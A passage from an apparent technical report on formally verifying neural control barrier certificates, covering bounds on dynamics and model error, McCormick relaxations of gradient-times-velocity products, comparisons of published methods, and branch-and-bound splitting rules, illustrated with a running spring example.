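The interval bounds give the exact range of the sine but don't depend on x. The linear bounds keep this dependence, so it can cancel against the gradient when the verifier multiplies the two. They also tighten faster as the range of x shrinks. When the range is halved in width, to between 0.75 and 1.25, the Lagrange bound on R drops from 0.1247 to 0.0297.

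The concavity rule also works where the Lagrange bound fails. For example, the second derivative of √x is unbounded near 0, so the Lagrange bound is infinite on the range from 0 to 1. But √x is concave, so comparing it with its midpoint tangent at both ends of the range shows that R lies between −0.354 and 0.

With several variables, the Hessian of each entry of f replaces f″. If M bounds its spectral norm on the box, R is at most ½ M times the squared Euclidean distance from c. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula that uses the full diagonal of the box as this distance, which is valid for an expansion around any point of the box. For an expansion around the centre, half the diagonal is enough, and the bound is four times smaller. In the sine example, using the full diagonal would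 widen the gap from 0.249 to nearly 1, about twice the gap from plain interval arithmetic.

For a nested formula such as sin(g(x)), the remainder is the slope of the sine times the remainder of g, plus the sine's own remainder over the range of g. A program can therefore build the expansion of a long formula from those of its elementary functions.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts) instead of boxes, and adapt the remainder to them. The formula in their appendix multiplies the lower limit of the squared term by the lower limit of the second derivative, and the upper limit by the upper. The formula is valid only where the second derivative is never negative. For a concave function, it gives a lower limit above zero, although the remainder is never positive. Using the smallest and largest of all four products as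 the limits corrects the error.

The alpha-beta-CROWN verifier that Li and colleagues describe needs no separate expansion, because f is part of the same graph as the certificate.

### Dynamics that are a neural network

Engineers often train a network to predict a system's motion when they have no good formula for it. Linear bound propagation can bound such a network just as it bounds h. A network with ReLU units has no second derivative at its kinks, so the Lagrange bound does not apply and bound propagation is used instead.

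The computation can be slow because dynamics networks may be much larger than certificates. In one test, Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three state variables. They then checked that a network with 128 neurons per layer stayed within 0.6 of the larger one in every output. The check used CROWN to bound the larger network on each of 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours on a desktop processor.

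If no formula or network is available, a Lipschitz constant L for the dynamics is enough for crude bounds. As in the grid test, each entry of f stays within L r of its value at the centre of the box. These bounds are constants, so they don't capture how f varies with the state within the box.

### Model error as an extra term

A proof about a model applies to the real system only if it allows for the difference between them. Suppose N(x) is the model, and each entry of the true velocity f is within ε of the corresponding entry of N. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that every trajectory of the real system is then also a trajectory of

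dx/dt = N(x) + d,  with every |dᵢ| ≤ ε,

for some disturbance d that may vary over time. A certificate that withstands every such d therefore also holds for the real system. In the derivative condition, the worst d pushes against the gradient in every coordinate, so

∇h · f ≥ ∇h · N − ε (|∂h/∂x₁| + … + |∂h/∂xₙ|).

The same model error thus does more damage where h is steep.

Suppose the linear spring model in the running example is accurate only to within ε. On the square from 0.5 to 1.5, the lower bound on the derivative becomes x₂² − ε(x₁ + x₂). For ε below 1, this bound is smallest at (1.5, 0.5), where it equals 0.25 − 2ε, so the proof that h rises on the square succeeds for any ε below 0.125.

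This h leaves no margin for model error on the boundary of the safe set. At (√6, 0), the model's derivative is 0, and the error term lowers it to −ε√6. The failure is real, since a small outward drift in position would carry the state out of the disc. A certificate for an uncertain model needs a positive margin on its boundary, which training has to provide.

Bounding each entry of f separately helps. In a mechanical system, the first entry is often just the velocity, which is exactly the rate of change of position. If only the acceleration is uncertain, the error term in the example is ε|x₂|, and the proof on the square succeeds for any ε below 0.5. Mathiesen and colleagues note that ε can differ between outputs and between boxes, so a poor model in one region need not weaken the proof elsewhere.

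When the model is a network trained to imitate a known formula, the bound ε must also be proved. On each box, Mathiesen and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to enclose the formula between two parallel lines. They then use the verifier Marabou to search for a state where, given those lines, the network could differ from the formula by more than ε. If Marabou finds one, they evaluate the formula there. If the difference does exceed ε, the state is a true counterexample. Otherwise, the Taylor bounds were too loose, and they split the box.

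Their method certified a network with three layers of 64 neurons for a low-thrust spacecraft, with five state variables and two controls, in 95 seconds. The solver dReal had not finished after an hour. For a simple model of a jet engine, they certified an error of 0.039 for a small network and 0.012 for a larger one, with both state variables between −1 and 1.

This check is needed even when the average error is low. One of their networks predicted 50 steps of a two-dimensional system with a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. The verifier still found initial states near a corner of the domain that led to prediction errors above 0.1. It certified the 0.1 bound on 99.03 percent of the domain.

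All this requires guaranteed information about the true dynamics, such as a formula or a Lipschitz constant. Measurements alone can't supply ε, for the same reason that samples can't prove a derivative condition.

### The best control is at a corner

In many systems the controls enter the dynamics linearly:

f(x, u) = f₀(x) + g₁(x) u₁ + … + gₘ(x) uₘ.

Control theorists call such a system control-affine. The dynamics may depend on the state in any way, but each control only scales a fixed direction gⱼ(x). The rate of change of h is then

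∇h · f₀ + v₁ u₁ + … + vₘ uₘ,  with vⱼ = ∇h · gⱼ.

Each control has its own term, so the verifier can maximise over them one at a time. If vⱼ is positive, the best uⱼ is its upper limit, and if vⱼ is negative, it is the lower limit. The best control is therefore always at a corner of the box of allowed controls. If uⱼ can range from −ūⱼ to ūⱼ, the best rate of change is

∇h · f₀ + ū₁ |v₁| + … + ūₘ |vₘ|.

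For a Dubins car, the state is a position (x, y) and a heading θ, and the velocity is (u₁ cos θ, u₁ sin θ, u₂). In the version that Hu and colleagues test, the speed u₁ and the turning rate u₂ both range from −1 to 1. The best rate of change is

|∂h/∂x cos θ + ∂h/∂y sin θ| + |∂h/∂θ|.

The car drives forward if h rises in the direction of its heading and reverses if h falls. It turns towards whichever heading has the higher h.

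Earlier methods tried every corner of the box of controls, and a box with m controls has 2ᵐ corners. The closed form, which Hu and colleagues prove for any such box, needs only the signs of the m values vⱼ. With ten controls, it needs ten signs instead of 1,024 corners. The reduction is small for the robots in their experiments, which all have two controls.

If the dynamics are nonlinear in the controls, the best control may not be at a corner of the control set. In the spacecraft model, for example, the dynamics depend on the sine and cosine of the thrust's direction.

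### One control for a whole box of states

The closed form applies to one state at a time. Within a box of states, vⱼ may change sign, and the best control changes with it. For example, a car heading straight for an obstacle should steer left from some positions and right from others nearby, and one box may contain both kinds of position.

A simple remedy is to fix one allowed control for the whole box. This is sound because the condition only requires that some allowed control satisfy the inequality at each state. If the fixed control satisfies it throughout the box, the condition holds there. The system doesn't have to apply this control in practice. The bound is loose wherever another control would be better.

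Hu and colleagues give an example in which no fixed control suffices. A mass has position x₁, velocity x₂ and acceleration u between −1 and 1. With the sign changed to match the convention here, their certificate is

h = 0.05 − ReLU(√2 x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(√2 x₁ − x₂),

on the box with x₁ between −0.1 and 0 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. At the boundary state (0, 0.05), u = −1 makes h rise at a rate of 0.93. At (0, −0.05), also on the boundary, the same control makes h fall at that rate. With u = +1 the roles are reversed, and with u = 0 the condition still fails at the first state. Splitting the box at x₂ = 0 solves the problem, since u = −1 works throughout the upper half and u = +1 throughout the lower.

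Their verifier uses this approach, fixing one corner for each box and choosing again after every split. If parts of a box remain unproved, it tries the other corners and checks whether the parts proved with different corners together cover the box. This is also sound because different states may use different controls.

A control in the interior can be best for a whole box, even though a corner is best at each state. Suppose u ranges from −1 to 1, and its coefficient v ranges from −1 to 3 over the box. Fixing u = 1 gives a lower bound of −1 on the product vu, and fixing u = −1 gives −3. Fixing u = 0 gives a bound of 0, which equals the true minimum of |v| and is missed if only corners are enumerated.

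Linear bound propagation can search for the best constant control, including values strictly between l and u. If the control's coefficient is v, the largest value of its term is l v + (u − l) ReLU(v). The ReLU has the linear lower bound s v for any slope s between 0 and 1. Substituting this bound gives (l + s(u − l)) v, which is the term for the constant control l + s(u − l). Optimising s, as alpha-CROWN does, therefore amounts to optimising the constant control. Splitting on the sign of v, as for any unstable ReLU, lets the control differ between the two cases.

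The Dubins car shows how much this can matter. Its allowed speeds and turning rates include zero, so it can stop. While it stands still, h doesn't change, so the barrier condition holds at every state of the safe set for any h. Yet with α = 0.1 and ordinary training, the method of Hu and colleagues verified only 70.0 percent of the boxes along the boundary, because it considers only the corners of the control set. Their test is also somewhat stricter than necessary, since it covers states in these boxes just outside the safe set, where h would have to rise. A baseline that replaces the linear bounds on the dynamics with interval bounds verified 61.7 percent.

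Vertovec and colleagues also maximise over the controls one at a time, but their printed formula needs a correction. It multiplies the lower bound on v by both limits of the control and keeps the larger product. With v between −1 and 3 and u between −1 and 1, this gives a lower bound of 1 on the maximum of vu over u, but that maximum is 0 when v = 0. A negative control limit has to multiply the upper bound on v instead. The products are then −3 and −1, and the larger, −1, is a valid bound.

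### The worst disturbance

A disturbance that enters linearly, such as wind, adds similar terms wₖdₖ, where wₖ is the gradient multiplied by the direction in which dₖ acts. If dₖ ranges from −d̄ₖ to d̄ₖ, each term is at worst −d̄ₖ|wₖ|. The model error above is the special case in which every state variable has its own disturbance, so wᵢ = ∂h/∂xᵢ.

The worst disturbance is also at a corner, and which corner is worst can also change within a box. But here the verifier must not fix one corner, because the condition has to hold for all disturbances. If w lies between −1 and 3 and d between −1 and 1, fixing d = 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while the true minimum of wd is −3. A sound linear bound is the chord of −|w| over this range, −½w − 3/2. It equals −|w| at both ends but is 1.5 too low at w = 0.

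At a single state, it doesn't matter whether the control or the disturbance is chosen first, as long as they appear in separate terms. The order can matter if the disturbance scales the control, as when a motor loses part of its power. If the controller can't measure the disturbance, the verifier has to find one control that works for every possible disturbance.

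## Bounding the product of gradient and dynamics

After bounding every gradient entry and every velocity, the verifier multiplies the bounds in pairs and adds the results. This step often loses more precision than any other. The terms of ∇h · f tend to be large and of opposite sign, and the derivative is the small remainder after they cancel. If the verifier bounds each term separately, it doesn't account for this cancellation, and the errors in the terms remain in the final bound.

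### Terms that stop cancelling

In the running example, the derivative is a sum of two products whose x₁x₂ terms cancel:

∇h · f = (−x₁)(x₂) + (−x₂)(−x₁ − x₂) = −x₁x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₂² = x₂².

On the square where both coordinates are between 0.5 and 1.5, the true minimum is 0.25.

Interval arithmetic gives a much lower bound. In the first term, −x₁ lies between −1.5 and −0.5 and x₂ between 0.5 and 1.5, so the product lies between −2.25 and −0.25. In the second term, −x₂ lies between −1.5 and −0.5 and −x₁ − x₂ between −3 and −1, so the product lies between 0.5 and 4.5. Adding the two lower limits gives −1.75.

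Both of these ranges are exact, so the whole error of 2 comes from adding them. The first term is lowest at (1.5, 1.5) and the second at (0.5, 0.5), so no single state minimizes both.

Such cancellation is common in mechanical systems. The two x₁x₂ terms describe energy that passes between the spring and the moving mass, and only friction changes the total. If a certificate resembles an energy, its derivative contains pairs like this, which are often much larger than the friction term that determines the derivative's sign.

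In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) bound h, the gradient and the dynamics separately, then minimise the condition as if the three were independent variables. Minimising the whole condition over the box at once would avoid the problem, but they rule this out because a standard nonlinear solver would need the network's second derivatives, which take too much computation.

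Bounding ∇h, f and h separately is sound, but it also loses the cancellation between the derivative and the term αh. With α = 1, the barrier condition requires ∇h · f + h ≥ 0. The true minimum of the left-hand side on the square is 2, at (1.5, 0.5), but the separate bounds give −1.75 + 0.75 = −1, so the proof fails.

### The four McCormick inequalities

Suppose a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂. Then a − a₁ and b − b₁ are both at least zero, and so is their product:

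(a − a₁)(b − b₁) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and moving everything except ab to the right gives a lower bound on ab that is linear in a and b. The other three pairs of distances work the same way:

ab ≥ a₁b + b₁a − a₁b₁
ab ≥ a₂b + b₂a − a₂b₂
ab ≤ a₂b + b₁a − a₂b₁
ab ≤ a₁b + b₂a − a₁b₂

These are the McCormick inequalities. The error in each bound equals the product of distances used to derive it. For instance, the bound in the first inequality is too low by (a − a₁)(b − b₁), so it is exact wherever a or b is at its lower limit, and its error never exceeds the product of the widths of the two ranges. Halving both widths reduces the largest possible error to a quarter.

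No linear bounds are tighter than these for a single product whose factors can take any combination of values in their ranges. *Convexification of bilinear terms over network polytopes* (2023) calls this well known, and says the relaxation they give is often weak when the variables are confined to a more complicated set. A gradient entry and a velocity are confined in this way because both depend on the same state. In the second term of the example, −x₂ = −0.5 and −x₁ − x₂ = −3 are each possible, but not at the same state.

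### A linear lower bound on ∇h · f

Vertovec and colleagues apply the two lower inequalities to each product in ∇h · f. Let a be the gradient entry ∂h/∂xᵢ and b the velocity fᵢ. Weighting the first inequality by η and the second by 1 − η gives

ab ≥ A b + B a − η a₁b₁ − (1 − η) a₂b₂,

where A = η a₁ + (1 − η) a₂ and B = η b₁ + (1 − η) b₂ are fixed numbers.

For a network, a and b are not themselves linear in the state, so the verifier replaces each with its lower or upper linear bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient. Adding the results over all n state variables leaves

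∇h · f ≥ p · x + q  for every x in the box.

The verifier then adds a linear lower bound on αh and minimises the sum over the box one coordinate at a time. The two upper inequalities give a linear upper bound on ∇h · f. If the upper bound on the whole condition is below zero at some state in the safe set, the certificate is false.

Some terms need no relaxation. When time is an input, its velocity is always 1 or −1, so ∂h/∂t enters the sum directly. The steering term in the Dubins car also needs no relaxation, where the turning rate multiplies only ∂h/∂θ.

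### The single-box calculation

In the running example, a and b are exactly linear, so the McCormick inequalities are the only source of error. The table gives both lower bounds for each product.

| Product | η = 1 (lower limits) | η = 0 (upper limits) |
|---|---|---|
| (−x₁)(x₂) | −0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.75 | −1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.75 |
| (−x₂)(−x₁ − x₂) | 1.5x₁ + 4.5x₂ − 4.5 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 |

Equal mixing, η = ½, averages the two entries in each row. The first product is then at least −x₁ − x₂ + 0.75 and the second at least x₁ + 3x₂ − 2.5. Their sum is

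∇h · f ≥ 2x₂ − 1.75,

and its minimum on the square is −0.75. The terms in x₁ have cancelled, which halves the error from 2 to 1, but the bound is still negative. On a square half as wide around the same centre, the error of equal mixing drops to 0.25, while that of interval arithmetic only drops to 1.

Now take η = 1 for the first product and η = 0 for the second:

(−0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.75) + (0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5) = 0.25.

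Both variables cancel, and the bound equals the true minimum. It proves that h rises everywhere in the square, without splitting it.

This choice works because the derivative x₂² is smallest along the edge x₂ = 0.5, and both chosen inequalities are exact there. On that edge, x₂ is at its lower limit in the first product and −x₂ is at its upper limit in the second. If η were also 1 for the second product, its inequality would be exact on the opposite edge, x₂ = 1.5, and the bound would fall back to −1.75.

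On some boxes, no choice of η improves on interval arithmetic. For example, the true minimum is 0 on the square where both coordinates are between −0.5 and 0.5. At the centre, every factor is midway between its limits, so the lower inequalities for each product have equal error, which is 0.25 for the first product and 0.5 for the second. Every η therefore gives a bound of −0.75 or less, while interval arithmetic gives −0.75, and reducing this error requires smaller boxes.

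### What tuning η would cost

The product alone gives no basis for choosing η, because the two lower inequalities have the same average error over all combinations of a and b, a quarter of the product of the widths. Shi and colleagues note that both are optimal for the multiplication by itself, but that this guarantees nothing about the final bound. For GenBaB they therefore made η a parameter that alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts together with its other slopes.

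The rest of the condition can also change which weights are best. With α = 1 in the running example, the chords of the two squares give h ≥ 3.75 − x₁ − x₂. Adding this to the constant bound of 0.25 gives a lower bound of 1 on ∇h · f + h. The best weights are now η = 1 for the first product and η = ⅓ for the second, which give a lower bound of 1.67, while the true minimum is 2. Equal mixing gives 1, the same as the constant bound, which is enough to prove the condition on this square.

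Vertovec and colleagues use a fixed η = ½ with α = 1. The example suggests that this default does little harm deep inside the safe set, where αh leaves a wide margin. Near the boundary, h approaches zero and the proof depends much more on the bound for ∇h · f. This fits their results, in which the regions where h or the barrier condition was close to zero needed the most splitting.

For the final product, tuning η by gradient ascent should take little computation. A system with n state variables and no control has n weights η per region. Changing them doesn't alter the bounds on the gradient or the dynamics, so each step only recombines numbers the verifier has already computed. The bound is a concave function of the weights, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a poor local maximum. In the running example, raising the first η from ½ and lowering the second by the same amount improves the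 bound steadily from −0.75 to 0.25.

The weights for products between network layers are harder to tune because there are far more of them, and changing one means repeating part of the gradient calculation. If tuning them takes twenty repetitions, it has to reduce the number of regions roughly twentyfold to save time overall. The hardest benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues required about three million regions, so a verifier might tune the final weights in every region and the others only where a proof narrowly fails.

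### Symbolic bounds for ReLU barriers

Hu and colleagues' method relies on the available gradient bounds for a ReLU network being constant over a box. The formulas below use the opposite sign from theirs to match this report's convention.

The method fixes a control for the box and bounds each velocity by linear functions of x. Suppose first that a velocity b(x) is exactly linear, and that the matching gradient entry lies between a₁ and a₂. Where b is positive, the smallest possible product is a₁b, and where b is negative it is a₂b. One formula covers both cases:

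ab ≥ a₁ ReLU(b) − a₂ ReLU(−b).

If the verifier has only linear bounds on b, it uses the lower or upper bound depending on the sign of each coefficient. The resulting bound is piecewise linear in the state x and has the form of a small ReLU network, as does αh. The method adds the two into one larger network and passes it to an ordinary verifier such as CROWN. It needs no η because the ReLUs select the right inequality wherever the velocity changes sign.

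Wang and colleagues, by contrast, first compute ranges for the gradient, the dynamics and h, and then combine them. Hu and colleagues show that their own formula becomes this interval method if constants replace the linear bounds on the dynamics.

The running example is not a ReLU network, but replacing its gradient with ranges lets us compare the methods on it. The first product is then at least −1.5x₂ and the second at least 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. The sum of these lower bounds, 0.5x₁ − x₂, has a minimum of −1.25.

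| Treatment of the gradient and the dynamics | Lower bound on ∇h · f |
|---|---|
| Both as ranges | −1.75 |
| Gradient as ranges, dynamics linear | −1.25 |
| Both linear, η = ½ | −0.75 |
| Both linear, best η | 0.25 |
| True minimum | 0.25 |

The second row improves on the first by 0.5. When the term αh is included with α = 1, the improvement is 1, from −1 to 0, because the linear dynamics can also be considered together with h at the same state.

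### A shared on/off factor

Bounding the gradient entry by entry has a further cost. Take again the mass with acceleration u that Hu and colleagues use as an example, with

h = 0.05 − ReLU(√2 x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(√2 x₁ − x₂).

In the part of the box where x₂ is between 0 and 0.1 and x₁ between −0.1 and 0, the second neuron is off. The gradient is −Δ₁(√2, 1), where Δ₁ is the on/off factor of the first neuron. With u = −1, the derivative is

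−√2 Δ₁x₂ + Δ₁ = Δ₁(1 − √2 x₂),

which is never negative. But separate bounds on the two gradient entries allow Δ₁ = 1 in the first term and Δ₁ = 0 in the second, which gives −√2 x₂.

Splitting into smaller boxes doesn't remove this error along the line where the neuron switches, because every box that crosses the line contains states on both sides of it. On that line h is 0.05, so with α = 0.5 the term αh adds only 0.025. The bound therefore stays negative wherever x₂ exceeds 0.018, however small the boxes are.

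Hu and colleagues test only boxes that the boundary h = 0 passes through, and in this region the boundary stays clear of the switching line. A verifier that has to cover the whole safe set can change the order of multiplication. For a network with one hidden layer,

∇h · f = Σ wᵢ Δᵢ (Wᵢ · f),

where Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights for neuron i. Each factor Δᵢ now appears once and multiplies the neuron's whole response to the motion. In the example, relaxing Δ₁(1 − √2 x₂) as a single product gives a lower bound of 0. The price is one product for each unstable neuron instead of one for each state variable.

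### Results of the symbolic method

Hu and colleagues tested three simulated robots that have to avoid a rectangular obstacle: the Dubins car with three state variables, a point robot with four and a planar quadrotor with six. The standard networks had hidden layers of 16, 64 and 16 neurons. The boxes along the boundary came from a grid with 20 intervals in each dimension, and the verified rate is the share of those boxes with a proof. The interval baseline is Wang and colleagues' method with the same limit on splitting.

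| Robot, ordinary training | α | Interval baseline | Symbolic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 0.1 | 61.7% | 70.0% |
| | 0.5 | 49.2% | 72.9% |
| | 1.0 | 44.8% | 70.6% |
| Point robot | 0.1 | 38.4% | 40.4% |
| | 0.5 | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| | 1.0 | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.1 | 31.4% | 35.4% |
| | 0.5 | 31.9% | 38.2% |
| | 1.0 | 29.0% | 34.1% |

The paper's headline claim is a verified rate 20 percent higher than the baselines'. Only two rows of this table, both for the Dubins car, show a gain of more than 20 percentage points. The average gain over the interval baseline is 7 percentage points, or 16 percent in relative terms, across these networks and those trained against worst-case disturbances of the state, for which most gains were smaller.

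The gain usually grows with α, as in the running example. The largest gain was 33 percentage points (rates of 54.0 versus 20.8 percent), on a Dubins car network with eight neurons per hidden layer and α = 1.

Without splitting, linear dynamics gave no measurable advantage. For the Dubins car with α = 0.5, the symbolic method without splitting verified 43.7 percent of the boxes, exactly as many as a second baseline that uses intervals and never splits. After training against disturbances, it verified 59.2 percent, slightly fewer than that baseline's 60.1. With splitting, the symbolic method's results rose to 72.9 and 73.0 percent, respectively. The constant gradient bounds are probably too loose on the original boxes for tighter bounds on the dynamics to matter, and a Taylor expansion of the dynamics can itself be looser than plain intervals when a box is wide.

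Finer grids have much the same effect as splitting. With 100 intervals per dimension, the rate for the ordinarily trained network was 95.3 percent without splitting and 96.3 percent with it.

Hu and colleagues also ran both methods on the Dubins car with α = 0.1 until every boundary box had a proof. The symbolic method was faster on small networks. On the largest, with hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons, the interval baseline sometimes won because each of its bounds takes less computation.

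One step of the experiments, finding the boundary boxes, is not rigorous. The program looks for grid cells where h has different signs at different corners, assuming that h is monotonic in each coordinate within a cell. It could miss a boundary that enters and leaves through the same face of a cell. Bounding h over each cell would fix this.

### Do products rule out high dimensions?

A system with n state variables has up to n products, each with its own error, so the approach may not work for more than a handful of variables. The drop in rates from the car to the quadrotor seems to support this concern.

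The number of products grows only in proportion to n, or to n times the number of controls if each control acts on every state variable, so it is not itself a problem. The bounds on their sum also loosen slowly as n grows. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (Boland, Dey and colleagues, 2015) studies sums of products of n variables, each between 0 and 1. It compares the gap between the upper and lower McCormick bounds, applied term by term, with the gap between the tightest convex and concave bounds on the whole sum.

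For sums that contain every pair of variables with random signs, the first gap is almost certainly at least √n/4 times the second once n is large. They also proved that this ratio is never more than 600√n. For control problems, an older limit of n, which they cite, is stronger. With six variables, term-by-term relaxation can therefore widen the gap at most sixfold. The lower bound of √n/4 exceeds 1 only when n is above 16.

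They also characterise the sums of products for which the McCormick bounds are as tight as possible. These include any sum whose graph, with a point for each variable and a line for each product, has no closed loop. A sum of gradient entries times velocities has this form, because each entry is multiplied only by its own velocity. Bounding the products separately would therefore not loosen the bound if the entries and velocities were independent. The error in ∇h · f arises because both depend on the state.

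The number of boxes needed to cover the region is a much larger obstacle. It grows exponentially with the number of variables, n, and errors in the products increase it further. Suppose all n products have similar errors. With interval arithmetic, the total error is proportional to n times the width of the box, so keeping it constant requires boxes n times narrower in every coordinate. This multiplies the number of boxes by nⁿ, or 46,656 for six variables. With linear bounds, the total error is proportional to n times the square of the width, so the boxes only need to be √n times narrower, and the factor falls to n^(n/2), or 216.

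This agrees with the limits the developers report. Wang and colleagues say the theoretical complexity of their method is still exponential in the number of state variables. Hu and colleagues consider systems with more than ten variables challenging because the number of boundary boxes grows.

One remedy is to relax several products together, which gives a tighter relaxation. *Extended formulations for convex hulls of graphs of bilinear functions* (2017) strengthens the McCormick relaxation by adding variables and inequalities. This can remove the error from relaxing each term separately, but minimising over such a relaxation generally requires a linear programming solver, and bound propagation is fast largely because it avoids one.

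*Closing the Loop* (2026) instead encloses a coupled function of several variables between linear bounds in one step, then inserts the result into bound propagation as a single node, so terms that cancel inside the function can still cancel. The method bounds discrete-time dynamics and involves no certificate gradient. For a derivative condition, it could tighten the bounds on products inside f, but to bound the product of ∇h and f in the same way, the enclosed function would also have to include the network's gradient.

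*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains the certificate so that loose bounds are sufficient. At each training step, the method encloses the gradient and the dynamics in zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The method bounds the product of the two sets and penalises the network wherever that bound violates the condition. The loss also covers the initial and unsafe states. When it reaches zero, the barrier is proved without separate verification.

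Their formula for the product treats the two zonotopes as independent, so it too loses the cancellation. On the running example it gives −1.75, the same as interval arithmetic. Both zonotopes depend on the same two numbers, one for each coordinate of the square, and adding the matching linear terms first would raise the bound to −0.75, the same as equal mixing. Training can compensate for the loose product by finding a network with a wider margin, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues report that their approach scales well with the number of state variables. However, a certificate with a wide margin may not exist for every safe set a designer wants.

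## Branch-and-bound over the state space

Looser bounds can suffice when the condition holds by a wide margin, but over a whole domain even the best bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Branch-and-bound starts with large boxes and splits only those where the bounds are inconclusive, since bounds tighten as boxes shrink.

### The loop

In the version that Li and colleagues describe in their tutorial, the verifier keeps a list of unproved boxes, which at first contains only the whole domain. It then repeats five steps:

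1. Take a batch of boxes off the list.
2. Compute a lower bound on the condition over every box in the batch, in parallel.
3. Discard the boxes whose bound is high enough.
4. Search the others for a counterexample, and stop with the answer "falsified" if one turns up.
5. Split each remaining box in two and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the proved boxes cover the domain, so the condition holds everywhere. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

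The search in step 4 starts from many states at once. It repeatedly moves each state in the direction that lowers the condition's value, and moves any state that leaves the box back into it. The verifier evaluates the condition directly at the resulting states, so loose bounds can't cause a false alarm. The same search runs over the whole domain before the loop starts, which quickly rejects badly wrong certificates. Counterexamples that this first search misses become easier to find as the boxes shrink.

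The order in which the verifier takes boxes off the list doesn't affect the size of a successful proof, because every box that needs splitting must be split eventually. Order matters if the certificate is false or the run has a fixed budget. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for computing the states that can reach a given set, settles a lot of volume early by taking the pieces with the largest estimated volume first, and it stops when its budget is used up.

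Each split replaces one box with two, so a proof that starts from one box and ends with N proved boxes has bounded 2N − 1 boxes in total. Published counts often include the boxes that the verifier later split. For example, Vertovec and colleagues report roughly three million regions for their hardest benchmark, but only about half of them were final.

Branch-and-bound can also split on neurons, as beta-CROWN does, and *Closing the Loop* treats both kinds of split as one scheme. For derivative conditions, splitting the state space is the usual choice because it tightens the bounds on the gradient, the dynamics and their product at the same time.

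### The running example in three boxes

In the running example, the derivative x₂² is at least 0.25 on the square where both coordinates are between 0.5 and 1.5. Linear bounds with equal mixing (η = ½) gave only −0.75. For a box with centre (c₁, c₂) and half-widths r₁ and r₂, the same calculation gives

∇h · f ≥ c₂² + 2c₂(x₂ − c₂) − 2r₁r₂ − r₂².

If x₂ is positive throughout the box, the minimum of this bound is 2r₂(r₁ + r₂) below the true minimum. On the whole square this gap is 1, which explains the −0.75.

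Splitting the square at x₂ = 1 gives two halves, each with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, and lowers the error to 0.375. The upper half has a true minimum of 1, so its bound is 0.625, which is positive and completes the proof there. The lower half has a true minimum of 0.25, so its bound is 0.25 − 0.375 = −0.125 and it needs another split. Cutting it at x₂ = 0.75 lowers the error to about 0.156 and gives bounds of about 0.094 and 0.406 on the two pieces. The bounds on all three boxes are now positive, which proves that h rises on the whole square.

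With interval arithmetic on a uniform grid, the error in a cell with side w and centre (c₁, c₂) is w(c₁ + c₂). The worst cell is in the corner where x₁ is largest and x₂ is smallest. Its centre coordinates add up to 2, so its bound is 0.25 − 2w. With eight cells per side, this bound is exactly 0, which doesn't prove that h rises. Nine cells per side, or 81 in total, are enough.

The comparison between 81 and 3 mixes two improvements. The table separates them. (For the middle column, the verifier halves x₂ if the sides are equal.)

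| Bounds | Uniform grid | Split the longest side where needed | Split by slope times width where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 81 | 21 | not applicable |
| Linear, η = ½ | 9 | 5 | 3 |

Linear bounds reduce the count by a factor of nine on the uniform grid. Splitting only where needed, along a well-chosen coordinate, reduces it by another factor of three.

### Where to cut

The simplest rule halves the longest side. In the example, it cuts the lower half of the square across x₁, since that side is now twice as long as the other. Both pieces then get a bound of exactly 0, and each needs one more split.

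The tutorial by Li and colleagues also describes a rule that uses the linear bound p · x + q the verifier has just computed. The rule halves the box along the coordinate with the largest |pᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ). This product of slope and width is how much the bound varies across the box in that coordinate. In the example, the slope in x₁ is always zero, so the rule cuts only x₂.

This rule also suits control problems, where one coordinate may be in metres and another in radians. Changing the units can change which side is longest, but it doesn't change slope times width.

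Li and colleagues often prefer this rule but say it doesn't always help. The rule measures how much the bound varies, which can differ from how loose the bound is. Suppose the condition contains the term 10x₁, which linear bounds represent exactly, and x₁ appears nowhere else. The slope in x₁ is large, but cutting across x₁ leaves the bound unchanged on the half with smaller x₁. Cuts can also help when the slopes are zero. On the square where both coordinates of the running example are between −0.5 and 0.5, both slopes are zero, so the rule ranks the two cuts equally. Yet cutting across x₂ raises the bound from −0.75 to −0.375, while cutting across x₁ raises it only to −0.5.

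Alternatively, *BernBRS* estimates how much each candidate split would narrow the gap and chooses the one with the largest estimate. In their work on certified models of dynamics, Mathiesen and colleagues split the coordinate that contributes most to the error of the Taylor expansion. This suits a check on the dynamics alone, but in a derivative condition most of the error may come from the gradient or the product.

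Vertovec and colleagues argue that cuts parallel to the axes are less effective because a barrier condition couples several coordinates. They therefore use simplices, splitting each at the midpoint of its longest edge. That edge can run diagonally, so the cuts aren't limited to the directions of the axes, as they are with boxes. Their experiments compare the whole method with dReal, so they don't show how much the simplices contribute.

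Simplices do worse than boxes on the running example. If the square is cut along the diagonal from (0.5, 0.5) to (1.5, 1.5), each triangle still spans the full range of x₁, x₂ and their sum, so the McCormick bounds don't improve and both triangles start at −0.75. Splitting longest edges from there takes ten triangles, compared with five boxes under the corresponding rule. Boxes suit this example because its derivative depends on x₂ alone. Diagonal cuts would work better for a condition that depended on x₁ + x₂.

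Branch-and-bound over simplices also starts with more pieces. The standard way to cut an n-dimensional box into simplices around its main diagonal produces n! of them, or 24 in four dimensions and 720 in six.

### Either-or queries

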